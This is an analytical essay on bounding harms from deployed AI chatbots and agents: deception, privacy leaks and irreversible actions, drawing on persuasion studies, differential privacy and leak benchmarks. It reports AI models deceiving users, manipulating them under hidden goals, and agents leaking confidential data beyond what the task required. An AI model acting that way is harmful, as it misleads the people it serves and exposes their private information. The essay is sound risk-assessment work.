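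Most of the clinic's patients get no such feedback, so the second result is more relevant to them. But each puzzle had two possible answers, and students in a preliminary test got them right only about half the time. A patient who has taken the same tablets for ten years may be harder to mislead about them.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. When it argued in favour, standard GPT-4o raised belief by an average of 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Newer models had larger effects.

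| Model arguing for the theory | Average change in belief | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions. Of the three models that complied, Claude had the smallest share of false claims and changed beliefs the most. It would therefore have ranked as the safest of the three under a limit on false statements. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate claims, partly by selecting true facts that suggested a false conclusion. The clinic can't rely on a fact-checker that examines one sentence at a time to prevent this.

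The false beliefs could be reversed, at least when corrected soon afterward. After their conversation with a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, participants talked to another copy that corrected the false claims. Their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But the researchers knew who had heard which falsehoods and could correct them immediately. A clinic that discovers a fault in its chatbot after a month would have to find the affected patients, some of whom would already have acted on what it told them.

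### From a belief to a decision

In Google DeepMind's study, by Akbulut and colleagues, 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive in another. A control group read cards that favoured one option.

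In the investment task, participants divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one. The first row below covers those who initially preferred the fund that the AI or the cards argued against. The second row covers all participants in the task and shows how many then staked some of a real bonus, worth about a dollar in the US, on their chosen strategy.

| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI told not to deceive | Cards only |
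|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Staked bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |

Compared with the cards, the AI raised the share of people who switched by about 30 percentage points, but it raised the share who staked money by only 8 to 10 points. Costello and colleagues also found a smaller effect on actions than on beliefs. The share of people who said they would post in favour of the conspiracy theory rose by 9 points after they talked to Claude, but this increase could be due to chance.

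There was no right choice between the investment funds, so switching funds isn't evidence that anyone held a false belief or made a bad decision. The results also differed by subject. For food supplements, the AI instructed not to deceive changed no more minds than the cards did. A clinic therefore couldn't take its estimate from the investment task.

Limiting manipulative tactics wouldn't necessarily limit their effects. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions called for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they didn't, but the AI was about equally effective at changing people's minds in both cases. People tended to be persuaded less when the AI appealed to fear and guilt, perhaps because they noticed these appeals.

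### One million conversations

Suppose the clinic joins a national health service whose chatbot holds a million conversations a year, and tests support an upper limit of 3 deceptive conversations in 10,000. The service should then expect at most 300 deceptive conversations a year. The actual number could be somewhat higher, because even if conversations are independent and the rate is exactly at the limit, about one year in twenty will have more than 328.

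Here is how those 300 conversations might lead to harm. The last three shares are invented.

| Step | Share of the previous step | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations held | | 1,000,000 |
| Chatbot deceives the user | 0.03% | 300 |
| User believes it | 50% | 150 |
| User acts on it | 20% | 30 |
| User comes to harm | 10% | 3 |

The estimate of three is very uncertain. If the share who believe could be from 25% to 75%, the share who act from 5% to 50%, and the share who come to harm from 1% to 50%, the result lies between 0.04 and 56. The 300 is more dependable because it doesn't rely on these shares. It is a cautious upper limit on the number of conversations that end in harm, since the later steps can't add conversations. It doesn't limit the number of people harmed, because a mother might give the wrong dose to both her twins or repeat the advice to a parents' group.

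The limit on the overall rate also doesn't limit severity, since a false claim to have read a film's reviews counts the same as a false claim to have checked a patient's record for drug interactions. It doesn't even guarantee that deception about medication is rare. If 2% of conversations, or 20,000 a year, are about medication, six of them would be deceptive at the average rate. But all 300 deceptive conversations the limit allows could be about medication, which would make the rate for that subject 1.5%, fifty times the overall limit. To rule this out, the service would have to test conversations about medication separately.

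The service can limit some steps by design:

- **Number of conversations.** The software can refuse to start conversation 1,000,001, just as a card issuer declines a payment above the balance.
- **Topics.** A filter can pass questions about medication to a nurse. If it misses 1% of them, the chatbot will handle about 200 such conversations a year, so it can't deceive more than about 200 patients about medication however badly it behaves. The 1% is itself an estimate. A stricter design would let the chatbot show only answers that a pharmacist has approved.
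- **Permitted uses.** Terms of use that forbid relying on the chatbot for doses won't stop anyone from doing so. A rule that a pharmacist must approve every change to a prescription will stop many, but a patient can still buy ibuprofen without one.

The service can only estimate how often the chatbot deceives users, how many believe it, how many act on that belief, and what happens to them. It can influence these steps by instructing the chatbot or warning users, but neither measure sets an upper limit on the harm. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a reminder to be honest, with permission to refuse unreasonable requests, cut four models' deception of users from 63% to 18%. Warning users may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some randomly chosen participants saw a warning before an AI tried to change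 their views.

### What unit to use

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) scores conversations for deception in four ways: whether a reply is meant to deceive, how deceptive it is from 1 to 5, whether it contains a deliberate falsehood, and how much it changes the listener's beliefs. The first three need only a transcript and a judge. The fourth is closer to measuring harm, but a language model estimates the listener's beliefs, whereas Costello and colleagues asked real people about theirs.

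A limit on false beliefs would account for misleading true statements, but someone has to decide how large a change in belief counts. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the AI without safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points on average, but only 7% of participants moved by 40 points or more. A developer could report either figure. False beliefs also differ in importance, as the film and medicine examples show.

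Counting changed decisions would leave out false beliefs that nobody acts on, including most false beliefs about films. But it would include good decisions, such as getting the flu jab. It would also miss a patient who already planned to take the ibuprofen when the chatbot falsely reassured her, because her decision stays the same, although an honest answer would have changed it.

### Harm compared with what

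The case of the patient who was going to take the ibuprofen anyway shows that judging harm requires choosing what to compare the outcome with. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) summarises the counterfactual comparative account, on which a decision harms someone if and only if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson expressed this idea mathematically in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), using causal models, which represent how changing one thing would change others. They argue that a definition based only on what actually happened gives the wrong answer in some cases.

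Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients would make a mistake with their medicines if they had no chatbot. Chatbot A prevents 20 of these mistakes and causes none. Chatbot B prevents 60 but misleads 40 patients who would have been fine. Either way, the number of patients who make a mistake falls to 80, so comparing totals doesn't show that B harmed 40 people and A harmed nobody.

Nobody can observe what the same patient would have done without the chatbot. A trial could compare 1,000 patients who use it with 1,000 who don't. If it found 80 mistakes in the first group and 100 in the second, the number of patients the chatbot harmed could be anything from 0 to 80. Every patient who made a mistake because of a false answer is among the 80, so the service can use 80 as a cautious limit without knowing what would have happened otherwise. It needs the comparison only to claim a lower number.

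*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that average harm can sometimes be kept below a limit the user chooses. It considers software that gives an expert a shortlist of answers. The software can harm a decision only if the expert would have been right alone. The method finds settings that keep average harm below the limit, under certain assumptions about how experts behave. It suits tasks that have a correct answer and data on how experts perform without the software. A health service rarely has such data about its patients.

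The counterfactual comparison can also miss harms that have a backup cause. Suppose the chatbot tells a patient to skip her insulin and she falls ill. If it hadn't answered, she would have asked a neighbour, who would have given the same bad advice. She would have been no better off without the chatbot, so the comparison implies that it didn't harm her. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead ask what actually caused the outcome. If we hold fixed the fact that the neighbour said nothing, the patient would have taken her insulin if the chatbot hadn't misled her, so the chatbot's answer caused her illness.

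Beckers and colleagues also compare the outcome with a default, a level of well-being that the analyst must specify. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) extends the approach from whether someone was harmed to how much. Every comparison needs a baseline, such as the default, and it is better to state it. If the service compares its chatbot with patients on their own, the 80 mistakes are consistent with no harm. If it uses nurses whose patients would make only 10 mistakes as the baseline, the chatbot has harmed at least 70 people. The service should therefore choose the baseline before the trial, for the same reason that it should choose the statistic then.

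### Deception without a loss

Suppose a patient refuses a medicine that she needs. A chatbot invents a story about another patient who died after refusing it, so she takes the medicine and recovers. On the counterfactual account, the chatbot has benefited her, but many people would still say it wronged her.

Akbulut and colleagues call this kind of wrong "process harm", as opposed to "outcome harm". In their view, manipulation always involves process harm, even if it fails or leaves the person better off, because it undermines her ability to decide for herself. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes a Kantian objection to deception in *The Right to Lie* (1986). The victim can't agree to being deceived, because the deception works only if she doesn't know about it.

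One objection is that a wrong that causes no loss is too minor to belong in a safety case. Doctors have given placebos and families have hidden bad news, often with good results. If the patient recovers, a safety assessor has no injury to record. The EU's AI Act similarly bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. But a patient who found out about the invented story would have reason to doubt everything else the chatbot had told her, including its accurate warnings. The service also can't know in advance which lies will turn out well, so it would have to let the chatbot decide when to lie.

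The people who run the service are moral agents, so they share responsibility for deceiving the patient if they know that the chatbot invents stories and keep using it. This is true even if, as some object, software can't wrong anyone because it isn't a moral agent.

If deliberately trying to mislead a patient is a wrong in itself, the service should count these wrongs as well as injuries. The attempt is a wrong even if the patient doesn't believe the chatbot or act on what it says. Harm occurs only if the patient does both, but it can also result from an honest error. So if all 300 deceptive conversations were deliberate, the service would have 300 wrongs to report, including those in which the patient saw through the lie, and perhaps three injuries. It could have the same three injuries but no wrongs if all 300 were honest errors.

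An upper limit on the number of wrongs is easier to set than one on the number of injuries because it depends on fewer steps. But some wrongs are more serious than others. A lie about a film review takes away very little of a patient's control over her life, while a lie about a terminal diagnosis may deprive her of the chance to decide how to spend her last months.

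## Privacy breaches

Privacy breaches are the non-monetary harm for which a developer can come closest to setting a loss cap. Records can be counted, so a developer can use software to block access beyond a set number, such as 500. Differential privacy, a mathematical method, can limit how much a published statistic reveals about any one person. But even with both limits in place, the developer doesn't know what will happen to the people whose private information is exposed.

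### Records, retention and separate accounts

The charity's agent can open 500 of its 40,000 donor records. This is a ceiling only if the charity specifies the period it covers. If the permission system allows 500 records a day and lets the agent choose which ones, the agent can read all 40,000 in 80 days. A limit of 500 different records over the life of the account would be more like a prepaid balance, because it would cap the total.

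The charity also has to decide whether to count records or people. An inbox is one account but may contain messages from thousands of people, and a doctor's note about one patient may mention her sister's depression.

A retention period limits how much data there is to leak. The clinic's chatbot holds 200,000 conversations a month. If the clinic keeps every transcript for a year, a thief who breaks in can copy 2.4 million of them. If it deletes them after a month, backups included, the thief gets about 200,000. However, a thief who goes unnoticed for a year can copy each month's transcripts before the clinic deletes them.

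The charity could also divide its 40,000 records among 80 accounts of 500 and give each account to a different copy of the agent. An attacker who hijacks one copy could then reach only 500 records. An assessor can test this by logging in to one account and trying to open a record that belongs to another. But if the agents can read a file containing the administrator's password, the upper limit is still 40,000 records.

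These measures limit what an agent can read, but an agent allowed to open only one record can still send it to the wrong person. Whether a disclosure is a breach also depends on who receives it. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which patients expect a physician, but not a bank's loan officer, to see. The example illustrates the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from.

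The clinic can partly address this by restricting which fields the agent can read and whom it can email. An agent that books appointments needs names and times but not diagnoses, so the clinic can prevent it from leaking diagnoses by blocking its access to them. The mail server can also refuse any address that isn't on an approved list. These restrictions work best for narrow jobs. They are harder to apply to an agent that answers a doctor's email, because it needs access to diagnoses and has to write to new people.

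### Limiting what a statistic reveals

Published statistics can reveal private information even if nobody outside the organisation sees the underlying records. Suppose a clinic reports 41 patients with HIV on Monday and 40 on Tuesday. A neighbour who knows that the only change between the two reports was one patient leaving the clinic can infer that this patient has HIV.

Differential privacy protects individuals' privacy by adding random noise, so that the results would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. The blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates the idea with a survey on illegal drugs. Each participant secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. A drug user therefore says "yes" 75% of the time, and a non-user 25% of the time.

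A "yes" from one person proves little, but researchers can still estimate how many participants use drugs. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. The remaining 150 came from the 500 or so people who answered truthfully, so about 30% of participants use drugs.

The parameter ε (epsilon) measures how much one person's data can change the probability of a result. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if

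P[A(D₁) = O] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P[A(D₂) = O]

for every possible output O and every two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data. The number e is about 2.718. In the drug survey, "yes" is at most three times as likely from one person as from another, and e<sup>1.1</sup> is about 3, so ε is about 1.1. With ε at 0, the output would be equally likely whatever anyone's data were, which would protect everyone perfectly and make the survey useless.

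Differential privacy also limits how much an outsider can learn about one person. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that an employee is in the clinic's database of HIV patients. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probability if the employee is in the database to its probability if the employee is not. Differential privacy keeps this ratio at or below e<sup>ε</sup>. With ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.718 to 99, or a probability of about 2.7%.

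For an initial suspicion p, the highest possible updated suspicion is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−ε</sup> × (1 − p)/p)

a formula that *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) gives in a more general form. It holds even if the employer already knows everything about everyone else in the database.

### Ten releases

If the clinic publishes two results with independent noise, the probability of seeing both is the product of their separate probabilities. The largest possible ratio is then e<sup>ε</sup> × e<sup>ε</sup> = e<sup>2ε</sup>, so the two values of ε add up. Here is how far a suspicion of 1% can rise after repeated releases at ε = 1.

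| Releases | Total ε | Highest possible suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 16.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 60.0% |
| 7 | 7 | 91.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.6% |

After ten releases, the employer could become almost certain without the guarantee being broken, so the guarantee protects very little. The employer may learn much less, because the table gives upper limits, not predictions. But a safety case that relies on the guarantee can't claim more protection than those limits imply.

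The clinic can set a total ε, subtract the ε of each release from it, and stop publishing when the remainder reaches zero. But equal amounts of ε don't correspond to equal amounts of information. The first unit raises the highest possible suspicion by less than two percentage points, and the fifth raises it by more than twenty.

More careful accounting can lower the total if the clinic accepts a small probability, called δ (delta), that the guarantee fails. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) calculates that for 100 releases at ε = 1, the best general method lowers the total from 100 to about 84 when δ is one in a million. At higher values of ε per release, the method barely lowers the total.

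### Privacy budgets for AI assistants

Zhang surveys systems that apply differential privacy to AI assistants that look up private documents before answering. Most of these systems have a stated ε for a single answer, often between 1 and 10. At ε = 10 per answer, 100 questions bring the total to 1,000, a figure *ScoreShield* (2026) also reports.

One remedy is to give each document its own budget and have the assistant stop using the document once that budget runs out. This keeps the total for every document below a fixed limit, however many questions people ask. In one reported test, the total was 10 and the assistant stopped using a document after one relevant question, so the second patient to ask about the same subject would have got an answer based on other documents. Another remedy is to create an artificial set of documents once, with noise, and let the assistant use only that set.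 The total then never grows, but no user can get details that the set leaves out. Reported totals for these systems are also typically about 10, which is enough to raise a 1% suspicion to 99.6%.

The total usually applies to a single document rather than to a person. If a patient has 20 documents in the database and the guarantee for each is ε = 10, Zhang's general limit for the patient is ε = 200. Two assistants with the same ε can therefore offer very different protection. Zhang argues that ε is meaningful only if the developer also states whose data is protected, how many answers the guarantee covers and which outputs an attacker can see. The US standards agency NIST, which finalised guidelines for assessing such claims in 2025, warns that a lack of standards makes the technique harder to use well. Its example is a software vendor who promises that nobody will ever be able to re-identify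 a person in the database.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy doesn't prevent people from learning about someone from other people's data. If a medical study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer who knows that Alice smokes can raise her premium whether or not she took part. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) and *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) discuss cases like this. Preventing such inferences would mean preventing the study from finding anything, so it seems reasonable to leave them out of the definition. But a clinic that claims to limit all privacy harm would have to count Alice's higher premium.

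The guarantee also covers only the outputs of the protected computation. Suppose an assistant gives noisy answers but displays the patient's file as its source. If the file weren't in the database, the probability of displaying it would be zero. Multiplying zero by e<sup>ε</sup> still gives zero, so no value of ε can cover the display. Zhang concludes that an assistant can't show its real sources under such a guarantee. An agent that can also send email, write to a shared calendar or save a log has more ways to release what it has read.

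For many jobs, a clinic can't run its AI agent inside a differentially private computation. Differential privacy suits statistics about many people, where no one person's data should affect the result much. An assistant that tells a patient her blood test result has to give an answer that depends almost entirely on her data, so the clinic needs another safeguard to ensure that only she hears it.

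The differential privacy parameter ε limits how much a data release can change someone's belief, but the harm depends on what they do with that belief. If an employer would dismiss a worker on a 3% suspicion of a diagnosis, one release at ε = 1 could raise their suspicion from about 1.1% to that level. Another employer might be certain of the diagnosis and do nothing.

### How often agents leak

In tests, AI agents often disclose private information even when nobody is attacking them. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on everyday office tasks in a simulated set of apps. In one task, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list, and the agent also sends personal items from that list. Each of the 117 scenarios specified what the agent had to share and what it had to leave out. The agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios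 on average, ranging from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model can also have a low leakage rate because it often refuses to act. One model leaked in only 19% of scenarios but refused to act in 42%. When it did act, it leaked about a third of the time.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task had a list of protected facts based on privacy laws. A language model played three people with different attitudes to privacy, and a fact stayed on the list only if all three considered it inappropriate to share. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate, and it included the candidate's confidential background check.

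The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. The software around the model also affected the leak rate, as Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, a different agent program. Almost every agent completed more than 94% of the tasks, so a high completion rate did not indicate that an agent would keep information private.

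The agents leaked private information less often when it looked secret. On average, they leaked 17.1% of protected credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences.

Running each task five times instead of once raised the share of tasks in which Opus 5 leaked at least once in Claude Code from 32.5% to 46.0%. The share would have risen to 86% if every run had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking, so the leaks were concentrated in particular tasks.

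These percentages don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and worded the instructions to make leaks more likely. Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios that cause leaks, and advise using their rates to compare agents rather than to predict how often agents will leak in deployment. The leaks do show that permissions alone can't prevent inappropriate disclosure, because the agents had permission to read everything they leaked.

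*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two safeguards on 389 tasks in which five models used working email, chat and calendar programs. The first was a privacy reminder in the prompt. The second was an auditor, GPT-5.4, which kept a list of the private facts the agent had read and checked each message before it went out. The auditor could let a fact through, replace it with something vaguer or block it, and Wang and Zhang tested three rules for making that decision.

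| Safeguard | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| Privacy reminder | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Auditor removes facts that identify other people | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Auditor removes facts the task doesn't need | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Auditor removes facts unsuitable for this recipient | 17.8% | 2.59 |

The best rule prevented more than 60% of the leaks while barely reducing helpfulness. It is a much better safeguard than the reminder, but it doesn't set an upper limit on leaks, because the auditor is another language model and still missed leaks in more than one task in six.

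### How large breaches get

A developer without hard limits might use past breaches to estimate how bad the next one could be. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) analysed 619 breaches reported between January 2007 and April 2015, each involving more than 50,000 items of personal information. They estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million items and would grow to roughly 300 million within five years.

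The breach sizes followed a Pareto distribution, cut off at that maximum. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. The share of breaches above a given size falls in proportion to size<sup>−α</sup>, so a lower exponent α means a heavier tail. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015.

With α at 0.37, about 43% (10<sup>−0.37</sup>) of the breaches that exceed a given size also exceed ten times that size, as long as the size is well below the maximum. In 2007, the figure was 27%.

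The average size of a large breach is a poor guide to the typical size because the distribution is heavy-tailed. In the fitted model for 2015, half of large breaches involve fewer than about 300,000 items, but the average is about 6.3 million because a few huge breaches account for most of the total. About one in ten involves more than 10 million items.

The average also depends heavily on the maximum. Breaches ten times as large are only a little under half as common, so the largest ones add the most to the average. Without a maximum, the average would be infinite. Raising the maximum from about 220 million to 3 billion, with α unchanged, would raise the average about fivefold, to 32 million. A limit on expected harm would then depend on the maximum, which is the number the analyst knows least about.

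In 2016, Yahoo disclosed that thieves had taken data from 500 million accounts in 2014, and then that an earlier theft, in August 2013, had affected a billion. In 2017, it raised the second figure to all 3 billion of its accounts, more than 13 times the estimated maximum. Both thefts happened during the period that Wheatley and colleagues studied, but their data couldn't include breaches that nobody had reported. In 2018, the hotel group Marriott announced a breach that it later put at up to 383 million guest records, also above the forecast for 2020.

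Wheatley and colleagues had evidence for a maximum breach size, because a model with a finite limit fitted the very largest breaches significantly better than one without. But their estimate of the limit stayed close to the largest breaches already on record, as such estimates tend to when a sample ends abruptly. They also left out almost 40% of breaches because nobody had reported a size. They warned that their limit might not be valid, noting that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion people.

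A later paper, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019), found that the sizes of thefts by hackers from US companies were becoming more heavy-tailed. A Pareto distribution with a maximum and a lognormal distribution, which has no maximum, both fit the sizes well. Past sizes therefore can't show whether a maximum exists or what it would be.

Yahoo could have set an upper limit without statistics by counting its accounts. The most that thieves can steal from a company is everything it stores, and separating access can reduce the most they can steal from one system. Wheatley and colleagues found some indirect evidence that separation works. At listed US companies, the size exceeded by only one breach in ten grew with a company's market value at almost the same rate as earlier research had found for the size of its largest division. This would be expected if thieves usually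 got into only one division. The match could also be a coincidence, so an assessor should still test whether someone who breaks into one system can reach the others.

### The same number of records

Wheatley and colleagues mention an average cost of more than $200 per stolen item. At that rate, 500 email addresses and 500 medical files both cost about $100,000. European data protection authorities have a method that tells them apart. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013), which the EU's cybersecurity agency wrote with experts from the Greek and German authorities, scores a breach with the formula

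SE = DPC × EI + CB

SE is the severity. The other terms have the following meanings:

- DPC, the data processing context, runs from 1 to 4. It starts at 1 for simple data such as contact details, 2 for behaviour, 3 for finances and 4 for sensitive data such as health, and the assessor then adjusts it to the circumstances.
- EI, the ease of identification, runs from 0.25, when it is extremely hard to tell whose data they are, to 1, when the data identify the person directly.
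- CB, the circumstances of the breach, adds points. Sending data to a few known recipients adds 0.25, exposing them to an unknown number of people adds 0.5, and malice adds another 0.5.

A score below 2 is low, 2 to 3 is medium, 3 to 4 is high, and 4 or more is very high. At the top level, the consequences may be irreversible and include death.

Suppose an agent emails 500 records to one wrong but known recipient.

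| What the records contain | DPC | EI | CB | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A florist's customers: email addresses that include full names | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25, low |
| The same kind of list from a pharmacy for people with diabetes | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.25, high |
| A clinic's test results with names, birth dates and email addresses | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.25, very high |
| The same results under code numbers, without the key | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25, low |

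The florist's and the pharmacy's lists contain the same kind of data, but a name on the pharmacy's list suggests an illness. The formula also gives a lower score when data is kept for less time. In ENISA's examples, a week of someone's phone call history has a DPC of 2, while a year of it has a DPC of 3 because it is enough to build a detailed profile of the person's life.

The clinic could use the formula to limit severity in advance. If its agent can read test results only under code numbers, and the key matching those numbers to names is on a system the agent can't reach, the worst disclosure would be a thief publishing the results online. That scores 4 × 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, at the bottom of the medium range. The same theft of named results would score 5.

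However, this is a limit on a score rather than on the harm itself. The ease of identification mostly measures how likely someone is to recognise a patient, so the formula mixes probability with severity. If a colleague recognises one patient from a rare disease and the date of a test, her harm isn't reduced to a quarter of what it would have been with her name attached. The points are also ordinal ratings, which causes the usual problems when they are multiplied, and ENISA says that they have no meaning outside the formula.

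The score also does not depend on how many people a breach affects. ENISA attaches a warning flag when the number exceeds 100, so a leak of 500 medical files gets the same score and flag as a leak of 5 million. A clinic that wants to limit both severity and scale has to state the number of records separately.

An assessor can score a breach only on what the organisation knows. If the charity's agent leaks 500 donors' names and addresses to one known recipient, the charity will probably give the contact details a DPC of 1 and calculate a severity of 1.25. ENISA would raise the DPC to 4 for a person whose safety depends on keeping the address secret, making the severity 4.25. But the charity doesn't know that one of its donors is in hiding, so it will report a low-severity breach.

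## Irreversible actions

Nobody can make the recipients of a leak forget what they read. But if a donor's address leaks and the charity warns her in time, she can still avoid most of the harm by moving house. A patient whose diagnosis leaks has no such remedy, because she can't change her diagnosis.

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Actions differ in how much of the damage people can repair, what the repair requires and how long they have to do it.

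| Action | What people can repair | Cost of repair | Deadline | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a file that has nightly backups | Everything up to last night | A few minutes of a technician's time | 30 days, if the backups last that long | Up to a day's lost work |
| An agent emails a diagnosis to the wrong person | Everything, if the mail system holds messages briefly before sending | Almost nothing | Perhaps 30 seconds | After that, whatever the recipient knows |
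| An agent recommends a fatal dose | Everything, if doctors treat the patient in time | A hospital stay | Hours | After that, a death that nobody can repair at any price |

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures an action by the loss that remains after cancellation, recovery and compensation within a chosen period. By this measure, a purchasing agent's cancelled draft order, completed order and signed long-term contract can do very different amounts of damage. The remaining loss is uncertain in advance. Mohammadi's simulation assumes that a buyer recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, but about one purchase in twenty loses more than 52%. The simulated system therefore cautiously counts every purchase as a 52% loss.

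Restoring a file doesn't undo what happened while it was missing. If an agent deletes a patient's record on Monday and a technician restores it on Tuesday, a doctor who couldn't see the record on Monday night may have given the patient a drug she is allergic to. A safety case that lists an action as reversible should include how long the repair takes and what could go wrong in the meantime.

### Recoverability

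In Nagaraj and Lee's estimate of severity, recoverability is the chance of timely detection times the chance of repair once detected. Suppose the clinic's agent deletes the notes of 1,000 appointments, and the clinic keeps backups for 30 days. There is an 80% chance that someone notices the deletion within that time, and a 95% chance that the backup then works. Recoverability is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%, so the expected loss is 24% of the notes, or 240.

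However, the clinic will lose either none of the notes or all 1,000. If its limit is 500 lost notes, the expected loss of 240 is well below the limit, but the clinic still has a 24% chance of exceeding it.

The formula shows which safeguard to improve. A perfect backup would raise recoverability only to 80%. Keeping backups for 90 days might raise the chance of noticing in time to 95%, and recoverability to about 90%. The clinic can measure backup reliability by restoring a few files every month. Measuring how quickly staff notice a missing file is harder, because they must not know about the test.

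### The prevention theorem

When recoverability is zero, rollback is useless. Nagaraj and Lee go further and prove, under certain assumptions, that review is useless too and only prevention can make an agent acceptable. The theorem concerns irreversible catastrophes, such as the large transfers in their simulation. It assumes the following:

- Total harm is a sum of separate harms, and safeguards reduce each one by a predictable share.
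- Enough review or rollback brings recoverable harm as close to zero as the organisation likes.
- Review and rollback have no effect on irreversible catastrophes. Only prevention reduces them, and each one costs at least θ (theta).
- The organisation measures harm by expected shortfall, and plans for the worst of a finite list of attack scenarios.

Without prevention, the expected shortfall is then at least

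θ × min{1, p*/(1 − τ)}

where p* is the highest probability of a catastrophe per session in any of the scenarios, and 1 − τ is the share of worst sessions in the average. If this lower bound is above the organisation's limit, no amount of review or rollback can bring the agent within the limit.

The proof starts by assuming that the organisation has unlimited review and rollback, which removes all recoverable harm and leaves only catastrophes. In the example, τ is 0.99 and catastrophes happen in about 0.594% of sessions, so they make up 59.4% of the worst 1%. Each costs at least $50,000, so the average over the worst 1% is at least 0.594 × $50,000, about $29,700, which is above the $2,500 limit. If catastrophes happened in more than 1% of sessions, they would make up all of the worst 1%, and the lower bound would be $50,000.

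The simulated expected shortfall is even higher, at about $148,000, because a typical catastrophe costs $80,000 and some cost far more. But a designer can calculate the lower bound from three numbers before anyone builds the agent, and learn from it that the design can't work.

Nagaraj and Lee describe prevention in their theorem as the share of catastrophic actions that the organisation makes impossible, but their formula reduces the size of every catastrophe by that share. With 99% prevention, it treats an $80,000 transfer as an $800 one. Both readings give the same expected shortfall with these numbers, and a cap on transfers could reduce a financial loss like this. A death can't be made 99% smaller, so for deaths it only makes sense to read prevention as the share of actions made impossible.

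### How rare is rare enough?

Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't rule out every agent that can do irreversible harm. The lower bound would fall below the $2,500 limit if catastrophes happened in fewer than 5 in 10,000 sessions. But the actual expected shortfall is about five times the bound, so without prevention, the rate would have to be roughly 1 in 10,000 to meet the limit.

Nagaraj and Lee give a separate argument against accepting a low rate. In their first simulation, 6.6 catastrophes per 10,000 sessions remained after the strongest review, which amounts to 660 per million sessions. They conclude that no limit on the probability per session is a meaningful safeguard at any realistic volume, and that the organisation has to make the catastrophic action structurally impossible.

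The strength of this argument depends on the number of sessions and on the harm. At the same rate, an agent that handles 1,000 sessions a year has a 48% chance of causing at least one catastrophe that year, while an agent that handles 100 would cause one about every 15 years. A firm might reasonably accept an $80,000 loss every 15 years and insure against it, but a clinic would need a much better reason to accept a patient's death that often. A limit on irreversible acts should therefore cover a period, such as a year, and the safety case should cap the number of sessions in that period.

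### Can review stop an irreversible act?

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that review has no effect on catastrophes. That assumption does not hold in Nagaraj and Lee's first simulation, where a reviewer who examines a harmful action blocks it nine times in ten, even when the action is an irreversible transfer. Increasing review therefore made catastrophes rarer, while increasing rollback made no difference.

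Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a share q of catastrophes, the lower bound shrinks to (1 − q) times its original value. They call the assumption a claim about how a particular system works, "to be defended per system, not a universal law".

| Share of catastrophes that review blocks | Lower bound | Simulated expected shortfall |
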